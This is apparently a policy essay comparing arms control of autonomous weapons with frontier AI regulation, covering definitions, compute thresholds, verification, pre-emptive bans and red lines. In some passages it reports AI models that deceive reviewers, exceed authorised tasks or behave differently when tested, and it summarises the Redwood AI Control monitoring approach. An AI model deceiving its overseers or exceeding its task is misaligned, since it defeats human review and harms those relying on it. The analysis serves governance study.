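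The weapons debate touched on the second meaning. In 2016 the ICRC warned about weapons that might set their own goals or learn after activation, and called them inherently unpredictable. Kowalczewska describes a 2022 proposal by seven European states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, to require human approval for any significant change in a weapon's mission objectives. The states also wanted a communication link and a way to deactivate the weapon, but did not require deactivation where it was not technically feasible. The proposed rules were meant to stop a machine from exceeding its task. Deception hardly came up, and there was little reason to discuss it, since a weapon with a heat sensor and a target library cannot mislead anyone about its intentions.

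OpenAI faced the second kind of problem in September 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

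A human in the loop cannot be relied on to catch a model that misleads its reviewers or exceeds its task. A drone pilot looks at a camera image that the weapon did not compose, but someone who approves an agent's request often reads the agent's own description of what it is about to do and why. Twenty seconds may be enough to review an honest description, but if the model is inclined to mislead, a careful reviewer may read every word and still approve the wrong thing. Warning reviewers about automation bias will not help much in that case. A model that exceeds its task is also hard to catch, because people review only the steps at which the system stops to request approval.

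OpenAI dealt with the problem before any customer could approve the model's actions. Its staff tested the model, compared the results with a standard and withheld the model. This control over release resembles what the ICRC called control at the development stage. In the weapons debate, control at that stage was usually less contested than later control, and campaigners worried that governments would use it as an excuse for having no control later on. For a model that may deceive people, control during development is probably more important than later control, though it depends on the company's willingness to act on bad results.

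Some researchers have tried to make human review work even when the system is untrustworthy. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research set out the approach in *AI Control* (2023). They assumed that a capable model might be working against its users, had a weaker but more trustworthy model check its code, and sent the most suspicious pieces to human experts, whose time was limited. As with reviewing 12 actions out of 600, people check only a small share of the work, but here a different model selects what they see and nobody relies on the agent's own judgement of what is harmless. The experiments used short programming problems whose answers a test could check. Experts would have much more to read if an agent spent a whole afternoon working on a billing system used by real customers.

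## Defining and verifying what is regulated

A rule that requires human approval has to specify which systems it covers, and outsiders need a way to check that operators comply. Diplomats in Geneva argued for years about how to define an autonomous weapon and seldom got to the question of how to inspect one. The first laws on frontier AI avoided that argument by basing coverage on the amount of computation used to train a model. This is easier to check than anything in the weapons debate, but it is only an indirect measure of danger. Lawmakers who have tried to define the danger itself have ended up arguing over definitions, as the diplomats did.

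### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*Stepping back from the brink* (Frank Sauer, 2021) describes the first two or three years of the Geneva talks as full of confusion. Sauer, a researcher who belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wrote that delegates had to separate autonomous weapons from remotely piloted drones and stop picturing mechanical soldiers. Many looked for a definition because earlier treaties had started with one; negotiators have to know what a landmine is, for example, before they can ban it. Sauer thought that some delegates complained about the missing definition to justify going slowly.

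Two weapons that armed forces already own show how much depends on the choice of definition. The Phalanx, the missile-defence gun, has a sailor on the loop. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area until it picks up an enemy radar signal, then dives into the radar. Nobody supervises it or approves the target.

A treaty that covered only weapons using machine learning, the technology Guterres and Spoljaric singled out in 2023, would not limit the Phalanx or the Harpy, since both can work without it. It would also allow the tank-hunting drone if programmers had written its patterns by hand, even though it would hit the same tanks as a drone that had learned from pictures. An army could get around the treaty by using older and possibly worse software.

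Some states preferred to define the weapons by their degree of autonomy. They called missile defences "automatic" because these stay in one place and repeat a few programmed actions within tight limits, and they reserved "autonomous" for machines that operate for longer and with more freedom. Sauer objected that engineers recognise no such boundary and often use the two words interchangeably.

A government can also define autonomous weapons so narrowly that no existing weapon qualifies. The British Ministry of Defence used to define an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". In 2018 China proposed a definition limited to weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that teach themselves new abilities beyond what people expect. No weapon in service met either definition, so a ban based on either one would not have required the two governments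 to give up any weapon they were using. A language-model agent comes closer to the old British definition than the Harpy does.

A functional definition, such as the ICRC's or the description governments agreed on in September 2026, is based on what the machine does. In Sauer's version, a weapon is autonomous if it completes the whole attack cycle, from finding a target to engaging it, without human intervention.

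| Basis of the definition | Phalanx | Harpy | Tank-hunting drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology: uses machine learning | Left out | Left out | Included if its software learned from examples |
| Degree: nobody can intervene after activation | Left out | Included | Included unless soldiers can call it off |
| Degree: understands higher-level intent | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Function: selects and engages targets by itself | Included | Included | Included |

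The functional definition is the hardest to evade, but it includes missile defences that hardly anyone wants to ban. Sauer answered that what matters most is which targets a weapon attacks, and he saw no humanitarian concern in a machine that shoots only at incoming munitions. That is mostly right, but an exemption for missile defences depends on the machine recognising missiles reliably. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified the aircraft as missiles.

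The need for human control also depends on the setting. Sauer was content for a frigate's defences to fire on their own for short periods on the open sea, but he wanted a person who understood the situation to trigger every shell from a tank with AI-assisted targeting in a city. He concluded that the search for a definition had been misconceived from the start, and that states should instead write down a duty to keep the use of force under human control.

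Laura Bruun, a researcher at SIPRI, reached a similar conclusion from the history of arms control. India had argued that states can't know what they are regulating without a definition. Pakistan and Palestine replied that autonomy is a capability which armies can add to weapons they already have, and that the technology is still changing. Bruun pointed out that a prohibition need not rest on a clearly defined class of weapons. Some treaties do ban a physical type, such as cluster munitions, but states have also written rules about:

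- a function, such as detonating when a person comes near;
- an effect, such as permanent blindness;
- a use, such as dropping incendiary weapons from the air where civilians are concentrated.

Bruun thought functions were the most promising basis for regulating autonomous weapons. States could prohibit any autonomous function that leaves users without the necessary control over targeting. This would not fully resolve India's concern, since someone would still have to decide how much control is necessary. But delegates would then be debating control, which is what they disagree about.

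In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), the lawyer Natalie Nunn recommended basing rules on what a system may do, whatever its owner calls it. She cited the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons as a warning. It covers weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and states have argued ever since about munitions that burn people but officially have another purpose. Yet the protocol on blinding lasers, which Nunn considers a success, similarly covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind. Bruun's history suggests that this wording caused less trouble because the CCW's outright bans mostly cover weapons that no state wanted.

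Definitions therefore seem to matter less than governments' interest in the weapon. In 2021, Sauer denied that the missing definition explained the lack of progress. The outcome in 2026 supports his view, because governments agreed on a description of autonomous weapons but still did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

### Counting operations

Frontier AI policy began with a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, traces the American figure of 10²⁶ operations to President Biden's executive order of 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had picked up the number. The figure is the total for the training run, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an otherwise careful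 comparison of state and European rules, mistakenly describes the unit as operations per second.

| Rule | Threshold | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | In force; the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Revoked |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year | In force |
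| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Enacted 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | As in California | Draft in the House of Representatives |

Congress may override the state laws. The House draft would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A draft from Senate negotiators would also displace them, and would let the federal government block the release of models it considers unsafe (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

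Anyone can estimate whether a model crosses a threshold with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about

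6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the American one. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ with a model of this size.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and a regulator can repeat it. No definition in the weapons talks was as easy to apply. But lawmakers care about what a model can do, and the number of operations needed to reach a given capability keeps changing. If better methods let a developer match Llama 3.1 with a quarter of the computation, the new model would take about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations and fall just below the European threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, a rate at which a fourfold reduction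 takes about 16 months.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, reduces training compute even further. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth of the European threshold, and the result may have much of the larger model's ability. New York's act originally covered distilled models, but legislators dropped that provision in the March amendments.

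Computation after training weakens the measure in another way. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they tend to do better the longer they work. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning for each of a billion questions, it would use about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, twice as many as in training, and none of them would count towards a threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the total in California's law does include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its main training.

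The thresholds can also cover too many models. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, although the original aim was to include only a handful.

Maldonado concludes that the definitions have no strong technical basis. That is true of the exact figures, but the threshold is still useful as an easy first filter, provided that somebody looks more closely at the models it catches and can add ones it misses. The EU takes roughly this approach. A model above 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer can try to show that it is less capable than the leading models. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities. The Commission can change the thresholds as methods and hardware improve.

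### Measuring what a model can do

A capability threshold applies to any model that can do some specified thing, such as break into a protected computer network without help. It covers a distilled model that can do this, however little the model cost to train. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition of this kind.

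The US government has already responded to what a model could do rather than to the size of its training run, although no statute required it to. According to CSIS, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, and the model's ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June made such reviews voluntary.

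The change from counting operations to testing capabilities resembles the change from technology to function in the weapons debate. In both cases, rule-makers started with how engineers build the machine, found that this did not reflect the danger closely enough, and turned to what the machine does. Matthijs Maas, who wrote a book on AI governance, doubts that bans on AI techniques can work, because a technique usually has both civilian and military uses or does not correspond to any particular harm. He prefers to focus on capabilities for both military and advanced AI.

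A weapon's function is easier to establish than a model's capabilities. The manufacturer of the Harpy, a loitering munition, knows whether it picks its own targets. A language model may fail a hacking test because it can't hack, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it behaves differently when tested. The developer also learns the result only after it has paid for training, when any dangerous model already exists.

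Another option is to regulate the company. A different Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) proposed rules for the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, much as American law already regulates banks and insurers whose products change quickly. California's revenue test partly takes this approach. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a developer that reaches the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million only has to publish a high-level transparency report. The danger is that a small company might build a very capable model.

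### Superintelligence in draft law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined the banned systems as those that "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in many fields, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The ban would also cover any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

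Because this definition uses the word "match", a model that performed about as well as a competent professional in law, medicine and programming might already qualify. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI. When the sponsors unveiled the bill itself three weeks later, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the banned systems as those that exceed human ability.

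Congress has not settled on definitions of AGI and superintelligence. A 2025 Senate bill on AGI and national defence, as summarised by BillTrack50, defines AGI as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes another Senate bill from that year, which defines a superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognition across most domains, works alone for long periods, and perhaps modifies itself to escape human control. A model could therefore qualify as AGI under the first bill and, on the same test results, meet most of the second bill's definition of superintelligence.

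In November Del Schlangen made the most detailed criticism of the Sanders and Casar bill, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Besides superintelligence, the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Any one of the six listed traits is enough. The first is a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Schlangen quoted the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. If the sponsors are right about this, the bill would outlaw models that frontier companies have already built.

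Schlangen's reading of the text is convincing. The sponsors could reply that they mean to reach today's models, since they also want to pause advanced development and write in their summary that the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But a pause that ends when an agency has written its rules is very different from a ban on possession with prison terms of up to 20 years. Most voters who saw "superintelligence" in the title would also expect a law about machines that do not exist yet.

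The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary but thought the proposal went too far.

Casar has since called for a narrower law against recursive self-improvement, a term that appears once, undefined, in the existing bill. The drafters would have to decide how much of the work a model must do before the ban applies. The ban would cover every leading company today if it were enough for a model to help its developer's engineers write code. If the model had to design its successor with no human help, a company could stay legal by keeping one engineer to approve the plan. China's 2018 definition of an autonomous weapon was too narrow in the same way, because a weapon with an off switch fell outside it.

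### What inspectors could see

Even a perfect definition of an autonomous weapon would be difficult to enforce. Sauer pointed out that arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on counting rules for weapons that both sides could define precisely, and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe counted military hardware. Nobody can count autonomous weapons this way, because almost any weapon can have autonomous functions and inspectors can't see them from the outside. An army could show inspectors drones whose software was set to wait for an operator's approval, then change the setting when a war began. Reading the code would help only if the army handed over all of it and never updated it afterwards.

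Training a frontier model leaves more visible evidence. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip in 2023, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. A developer would need 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations with 100,000 of these chips, or about 19 months with 5,000. Training quickly therefore requires many chips, which come from a small number of factories and usually sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

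*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This would require permission to enter but no new technology. Chips could also report their location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers in known places, but somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else. Neither method finds undeclared chips, so Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for hidden data centres.

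Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what they are used for. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to see whether the results matched. They would then add up the chip-hours left unaccounted for and check that there were too few for a forbidden training run. They would have to do the rerunning in a computing centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

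A cruder method is to restrict the connections between chips. In one proposed example, a group of 128 chips has fast links between its own chips and very slow links to the outside. The group can still answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but it can't exchange data with other groups fast enough for them to train a large model together.

Distributed training makes verification harder. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have as many chips as the developer in the example above, and if engineers learn to train efficiently over long distances, inspectors will have to watch fairly small sites as well. Better training methods also make verification harder, since a dangerous model might eventually need so few operations that its training looks like ordinary business computing. Scher and Thiergart thought verification was probably feasible given strong political will, but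 most of the methods they examined still required years of research.

A check on chips also can't show whether a model is safe or what it can do. Inspectors would have to test the model and have proof that it was the one in use. Secure areas on existing chips might provide that proof, though perhaps not against a determined government. Once training is over, the model is a file that people can copy or steal, and it runs on far fewer chips than it took to train. A software setting determines whether an agent must ask for approval before it acts, as it does in the drone. Inspectors could therefore be certain that nobody had trained a new frontier model at a data centre without knowing how much freedom its agents had.

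Domestic regulators have an easier task because they can demand documents and punish lies. California's law, SB 53, relies on companies to assess their own risks and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach as a way to learn about the risks before writing stricter rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about whistleblowers, who can reveal things that chips don't record. Illinois went further than California by requiring outside audits.

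There is little evidence that anyone designed these measures with the Geneva talks in mind. CSIS traces the compute thresholds in American bills to Biden's executive order, and Scher and Thiergart justify their focus on training compute by citing that order and the EU's AI Act. "Trust but verify" was Ronald Reagan's favourite proverb in nuclear talks with the Soviet Union, where arms controllers also learned to count weapons. Maas did study military and advanced AI together, but as a scholar comparing the two.

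The closest resemblance is in record-keeping. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed that armies keep sealed records of each attack, including the operator's decision, so that inspectors could later confirm a person had been in control. A data centre's register of the work its chips do would serve much the same purpose. But accountants and computer engineers have long kept tamper-proof logs, so the designers of the chip registers could easily have got the idea from them.

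## Bans in advance and red lines

From 2012, campaigners against autonomous weapons demanded a pre-emptive ban, partly because a ban is easier to verify when nobody yet owns what it forbids. There are no stockpiles to find and no manufacturers defending their sales. People who work on AI policy more often ask for red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that are prohibited whatever their benefits. The best-known evidence that early bans work is a 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, which supports narrow red lines for AI fairly well but gives little support to a ban on the most capable models.

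### The argument for acting early

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, argues for banning autonomous weapons in advance. It says the harm would be grave because machines without compassion would choose whom to kill, and cheap weapons would soon reach repressive governments and armed groups. Experts disagreed about whether software would ever reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers. In response, Human Rights Watch cited the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action when serious harm is likely.

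Waiting also makes a ban harder to get. An army that has bought a weapon, trained its soldiers to use it and planned its battles around it will not readily give it up, and by then the manufacturer has jobs and exports to protect. In June 2026 the ICRC argued that the risks of autonomous weapons will be "far harder to contain" once armies deploy them widely, but in the same paper it called the weapons "already a reality". It is too late to pre-empt the Harpy, which armed forces have owned for decades. States could still act early to ban the kinds that the ICRC finds unacceptable, such as weapons that target people directly, and restrict the rest, as the two-tier approach proposes.

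### The ban on blinding lasers

Armies became interested in lasers in the mid-1960s, and about thirty countries explored military uses over the following decades. A laser can measure the distance to a tank, guide a bomb to it or burn out its sights, and the same beam can destroy the crew's eyes. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) recounts how blinding lasers first came up at diplomatic meetings in the 1970s, where delegates grouped them with other future weapons, which seemed less urgent than napalm.

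In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland decided to pursue a ban on blinding laser weapons. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of technical, medical and legal experts, who described an injury that was permanent, that no prosthesis could ease and that anyone could imagine. The ICRC tried to persuade governments mainly with this evidence, but it also ran a public campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. At the 1995 review conference it warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and that manufacturers were about to export these lasers on a large scale.

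Blinding lasers were cheap, which gave rich countries a selfish reason to agree to a ban. Experts at the 1991 meeting estimated that developed countries would be the only ones with these weapons for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this reasoning helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers than if everyone did.

France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, while Britain and the United States wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind permanently. The United States had at first opposed any ban, but later adopted a national policy against using such weapons, became a leading supporter of the protocol, and got its narrower wording in a closed meeting. The protocol, adopted in Vienna in October 1995, forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently. It permits lasers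 designed to kill and laser rangefinders that blind people by accident.

The protocol on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, yet Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, found that no party had ever violated it and that no state had used the weapons in armed conflict. The ban worked, but perhaps not because it came early. Crootof attributes its success to how little states gave up. To stop an approaching driver, soldiers can often use a dazzler, which blinds people only temporarily, as American forces did in Iraq.

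Blinding lasers were both new and dispensable, so this case alone cannot show which mattered. Other cases suggest that usefulness matters more than timing. In 1899 European governments agreed not to fire shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas, before any army had used them in quantity. Both sides fired millions of them in the First World War. Landmines had been in use for over a century when most states banned them in 1997. Armies had thought them indispensable, and Rosert and Sauer note that campaigners first had to produce studies showing that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave that treaty because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had convinced them that they might need mines. These few cases are not a random sample, but in each the ban held only while governments thought they could do without the weapon.

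### Why autonomous weapons and AI are harder cases

Rosert and Sauer compared the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons, and concluded that campaigners against autonomous weapons had copied the earlier campaigns too closely. Autonomy is a function, not a type of weapon, so campaigners have no clear category to condemn. Autonomous weapons also cause no distinctive injury. A soldier's blindness or a farmer's missing leg is evidence of a particular weapon, but a missile does the same damage whether a person or a program chose the target.

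The legal argument for a ban is also weaker. States banned blinding lasers because they cause soldiers unnecessary suffering, and landmines because they harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Autonomous weapons need not have either effect, and better software may weaken the claim that they kill indiscriminately. Rosert and Sauer therefore advised campaigners to argue that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity. They also preferred requiring human control to banning the weapons, as Sauer did again in 2021.

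Crootof attributes the protocol's success to the lasers' low military value. Rosert and Sauer do not, and they list the attractions of a silent beam that needs no ammunition. Crootof's argument is the more important one for AI. Crootof combined two studies of earlier bans into a list of 12 conditions that make success more likely. For example, the weapon should be ineffective or replaceable, armies should not have adopted it yet, and outsiders should be able to detect violations. Autonomous weapons clearly met only one condition, an active public campaign. Most obviously, they are not ineffective or replaceable, since they can fight where a person would die or react too slowly.

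Human Rights Watch had conceded that autonomous weapons, unlike blinding lasers, might transform warfare, but thought this made a ban more pressing. Crootof objected that this potential also makes states less willing to give the weapons up. Both are right, because Human Rights Watch was arguing about whether a ban is desirable and Crootof about whether governments will accept one.

Frontier AI fits Crootof's list even less well. Companies earn money from it, armed forces want it, and no substitute can do the same range of work. Banning frontier models would be like banning all lasers, including rangefinders. But some red lines for AI would require states to give up as little as the laser protocol did. A government that forbids its armed forces to let AI launch nuclear weapons loses little, because officers can launch them instead. No legitimate business depends on generating sexual images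 of children. The laser protocol is a good precedent for red lines like these.

### Red lines in Brussels

Autonomous weapons were among the first proposed red lines in European AI policy. In 2018 the European Commission appointed the 52 experts who wrote its guidelines on trustworthy AI. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that two of the experts had the task of defining what Europe should never do with AI: Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops, they proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

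Metzinger said that industry representatives then pushed to delete the term from the whole document. The final guidelines of April 2019 contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Of the 52 experts, 23 came from companies and three from lobbying associations, for an industry total of 26. Only four members were experts in ethics.

Independent evidence supports the first half of this account. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a law firm's note on the draft published in December 2018, mentions an earlier leaked version with a list of "Red Lines for the application of AI". The published draft had "critical concerns" instead, and the experts admitted they had not agreed on how serious these were.

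The evidence about who removed the term comes from one side of the dispute. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the technology lobby DigitalEurope had made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment, but he had helped Metzinger with some of the rejected text and was not a neutral witness. Metzinger is probably right about the industry's role, since two members described it in similar terms and the lobbyist they blamed did not deny it.

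Industry did not push for every deletion, however. AI HLEG's December *Draft Ethics Guidelines* also included a section on long-term risks, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to resign if those concerns stayed. The group reduced them to a footnote.

The draft's passage on weapons borrows from the autonomous weapons debate. It describes weapons that operate "without meaningful human control over the critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, which combines Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" with the ICRC's "critical functions". It also endorses a European Parliament resolution calling for a common legally binding position on such weapons. But the experts added that autonomous weapons might reduce harm to civilians, a reservation that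 would not fit with a red line.

The experts' second report, in June 2019, was firmer about civilian AI than about weapons. It called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals and proposed classifying AI systems by risk, according to *An EU Approach to AI* from the IIEA, a Dublin think tank. It only invited scientists to debate a possible moratorium on offensive weapons systems, according to *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges* from COMECE, a commission of Catholic bishops.

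Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but the best in the world. He thought only the next European Commission could realistically draw convincing red lines, according to an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. That next Commission largely did so with the AI Act of 2024, which prohibits social scoring and some uses of face recognition in public places, and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. Of the four subjects that Klöver and Fanta mention, only autonomous weapons are missing, because the act does not apply to military systems.

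### From Beijing to the Global Call

In March 2024 the term reappeared in a statement by Chinese and Western scientists, this time not applied to autonomous weapons. They met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, hosted by the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit project, and the Beijing Academy of AI. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* lists 24 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* also names Stuart Russell.

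In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the scientists listed five things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, and deceive its makers. The item on weapons is about chatbots that explain how to make a pathogen, not drones. They wrote that humanity "again needs to coordinate to avert a catastrophe", with "again" referring to the Cold War. Russell, Bengio and Hinton had all signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons and so knew that debate well, but they chose a nuclear precedent.

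Two months later, governments and companies at the Seoul AI summit adopted a softer version. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, reports that 27 countries and the European Union promised to identify risk thresholds that frontier models must not cross without effective safeguards. Twenty technology organisations promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A red line forbids something whatever the precautions, but a company that signed in Seoul may cross its threshold once it considers its precautions adequate. The promise leaves that judgement to each organisation, much as the American wording on autonomous weapons leaves it to each armed force.

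The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to go further and reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By mid-2026 it had the support of more than 300 prominent signatories and 90 organisations. It did not commit to a particular list of red lines, but its examples fall into two groups.

Red lines on uses restrict what people may do with AI. The example on weapons would prohibit deploying or using systems "for killing a human without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". Others concern nuclear launch decisions, mass surveillance and the impersonation of people. The weapons rule is close to what Article 36 asked for in 2013, and it also leaves open how long and how widely a weapon may search before human control stops being meaningful.

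Red lines on behaviours restrict what an AI system itself may do, even if its user asks for it. The OECD post uses impersonation to show how they differ from red lines on uses. Under a rule on uses, a fraudster breaks the law by telling a model to pose as someone's daughter on the phone. Under a rule on behaviours, the developer must build a model that never claims to be human, whoever asks. Rules on uses resemble most of the laws of war, which bind the people who use a weapon, while rules on behaviours are closer to the safety rules for aircraft and nuclear power stations, which require makers to show in advance that their machines are safe.

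The distinction is useful, but the Global Call does not apply it consistently. One of its examples of a ban on behaviour prohibits developing AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without authorisation. This bans a capability, because a model that could copy itself to another computer would break the rule even if it never did so.

The Global Call's organisers cite treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, landmines, the ozone layer and the high seas as proof that states can agree. They took an item for their list and a phrase about control from the autonomous weapons debate, but apparently not that debate's favourite precedent, the blinding-laser protocol, which they don't mention.

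### Banning a capability

The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement of October 2025 proposes a straightforward capability ban. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would apply whether a company wanted superintelligence for medicine or for war.

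Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would turn a similar idea into American law. It is meant to stop anyone from building machines that people could not control. Congress has not passed it, and Casar now prioritizes a narrower law on recursive self-improvement.

| What is banned | Example | Who must comply | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | Killing people without meaningful human control | Armed forces | The same software for other purposes |
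| A behaviour | Helping someone make a biological weapon | Developers | A model that reliably refuses |
| A capability | Superintelligence | Developers and, under the bill, owners and funders | Less capable models |

A ban on a use assumes that somebody controls the machine and could decide not to use it. Supporters of the superintelligence statement fear a machine that nobody could control, and a rule about its use would then come too late. Their argument for acting early therefore differs from that of the campaigners against autonomous weapons. An army may be reluctant to scrap autonomous weapons it has bought, but it still can, whereas people who lost control of a superintelligence might be unable to reverse the mistake.

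Governments gave up blinding lasers because they did not need them, while a superintelligence that did what its owner wanted would be more useful than any weapon. But if nobody could control it, it would be worthless even to its owner. Governments might then accept a ban for the same reason militaries did in 1995, because they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. So the prospects for a ban depend largely on whether governments believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. American and Chinese companies are still competing to build the most capable models, which suggests that their governments do not believe this yet, or at least not firmly enough to stop them.

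The signatories' conditions make the proposed ban temporary in principle. In 2013, Christof Heyns also proposed a temporary moratorium, on autonomous weapons, although there is no evidence that anyone took the idea from him. His condition was easier to apply, because anyone can tell whether states have agreed on a framework. Nobody has specified who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus on superintelligence, or how many dissenters would prevent one.

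### Boundaries, proof and lost benefits

Critics doubt that anyone can draw the lines clearly. The scientists in Beijing wanted to stop AI systems from unduly increasing their power, but a model also gains a little power when it looks up a fact or asks for a faster computer. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed such problems privately in London. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, some argued that any limit on self-improvement would be arbitrary because AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems.

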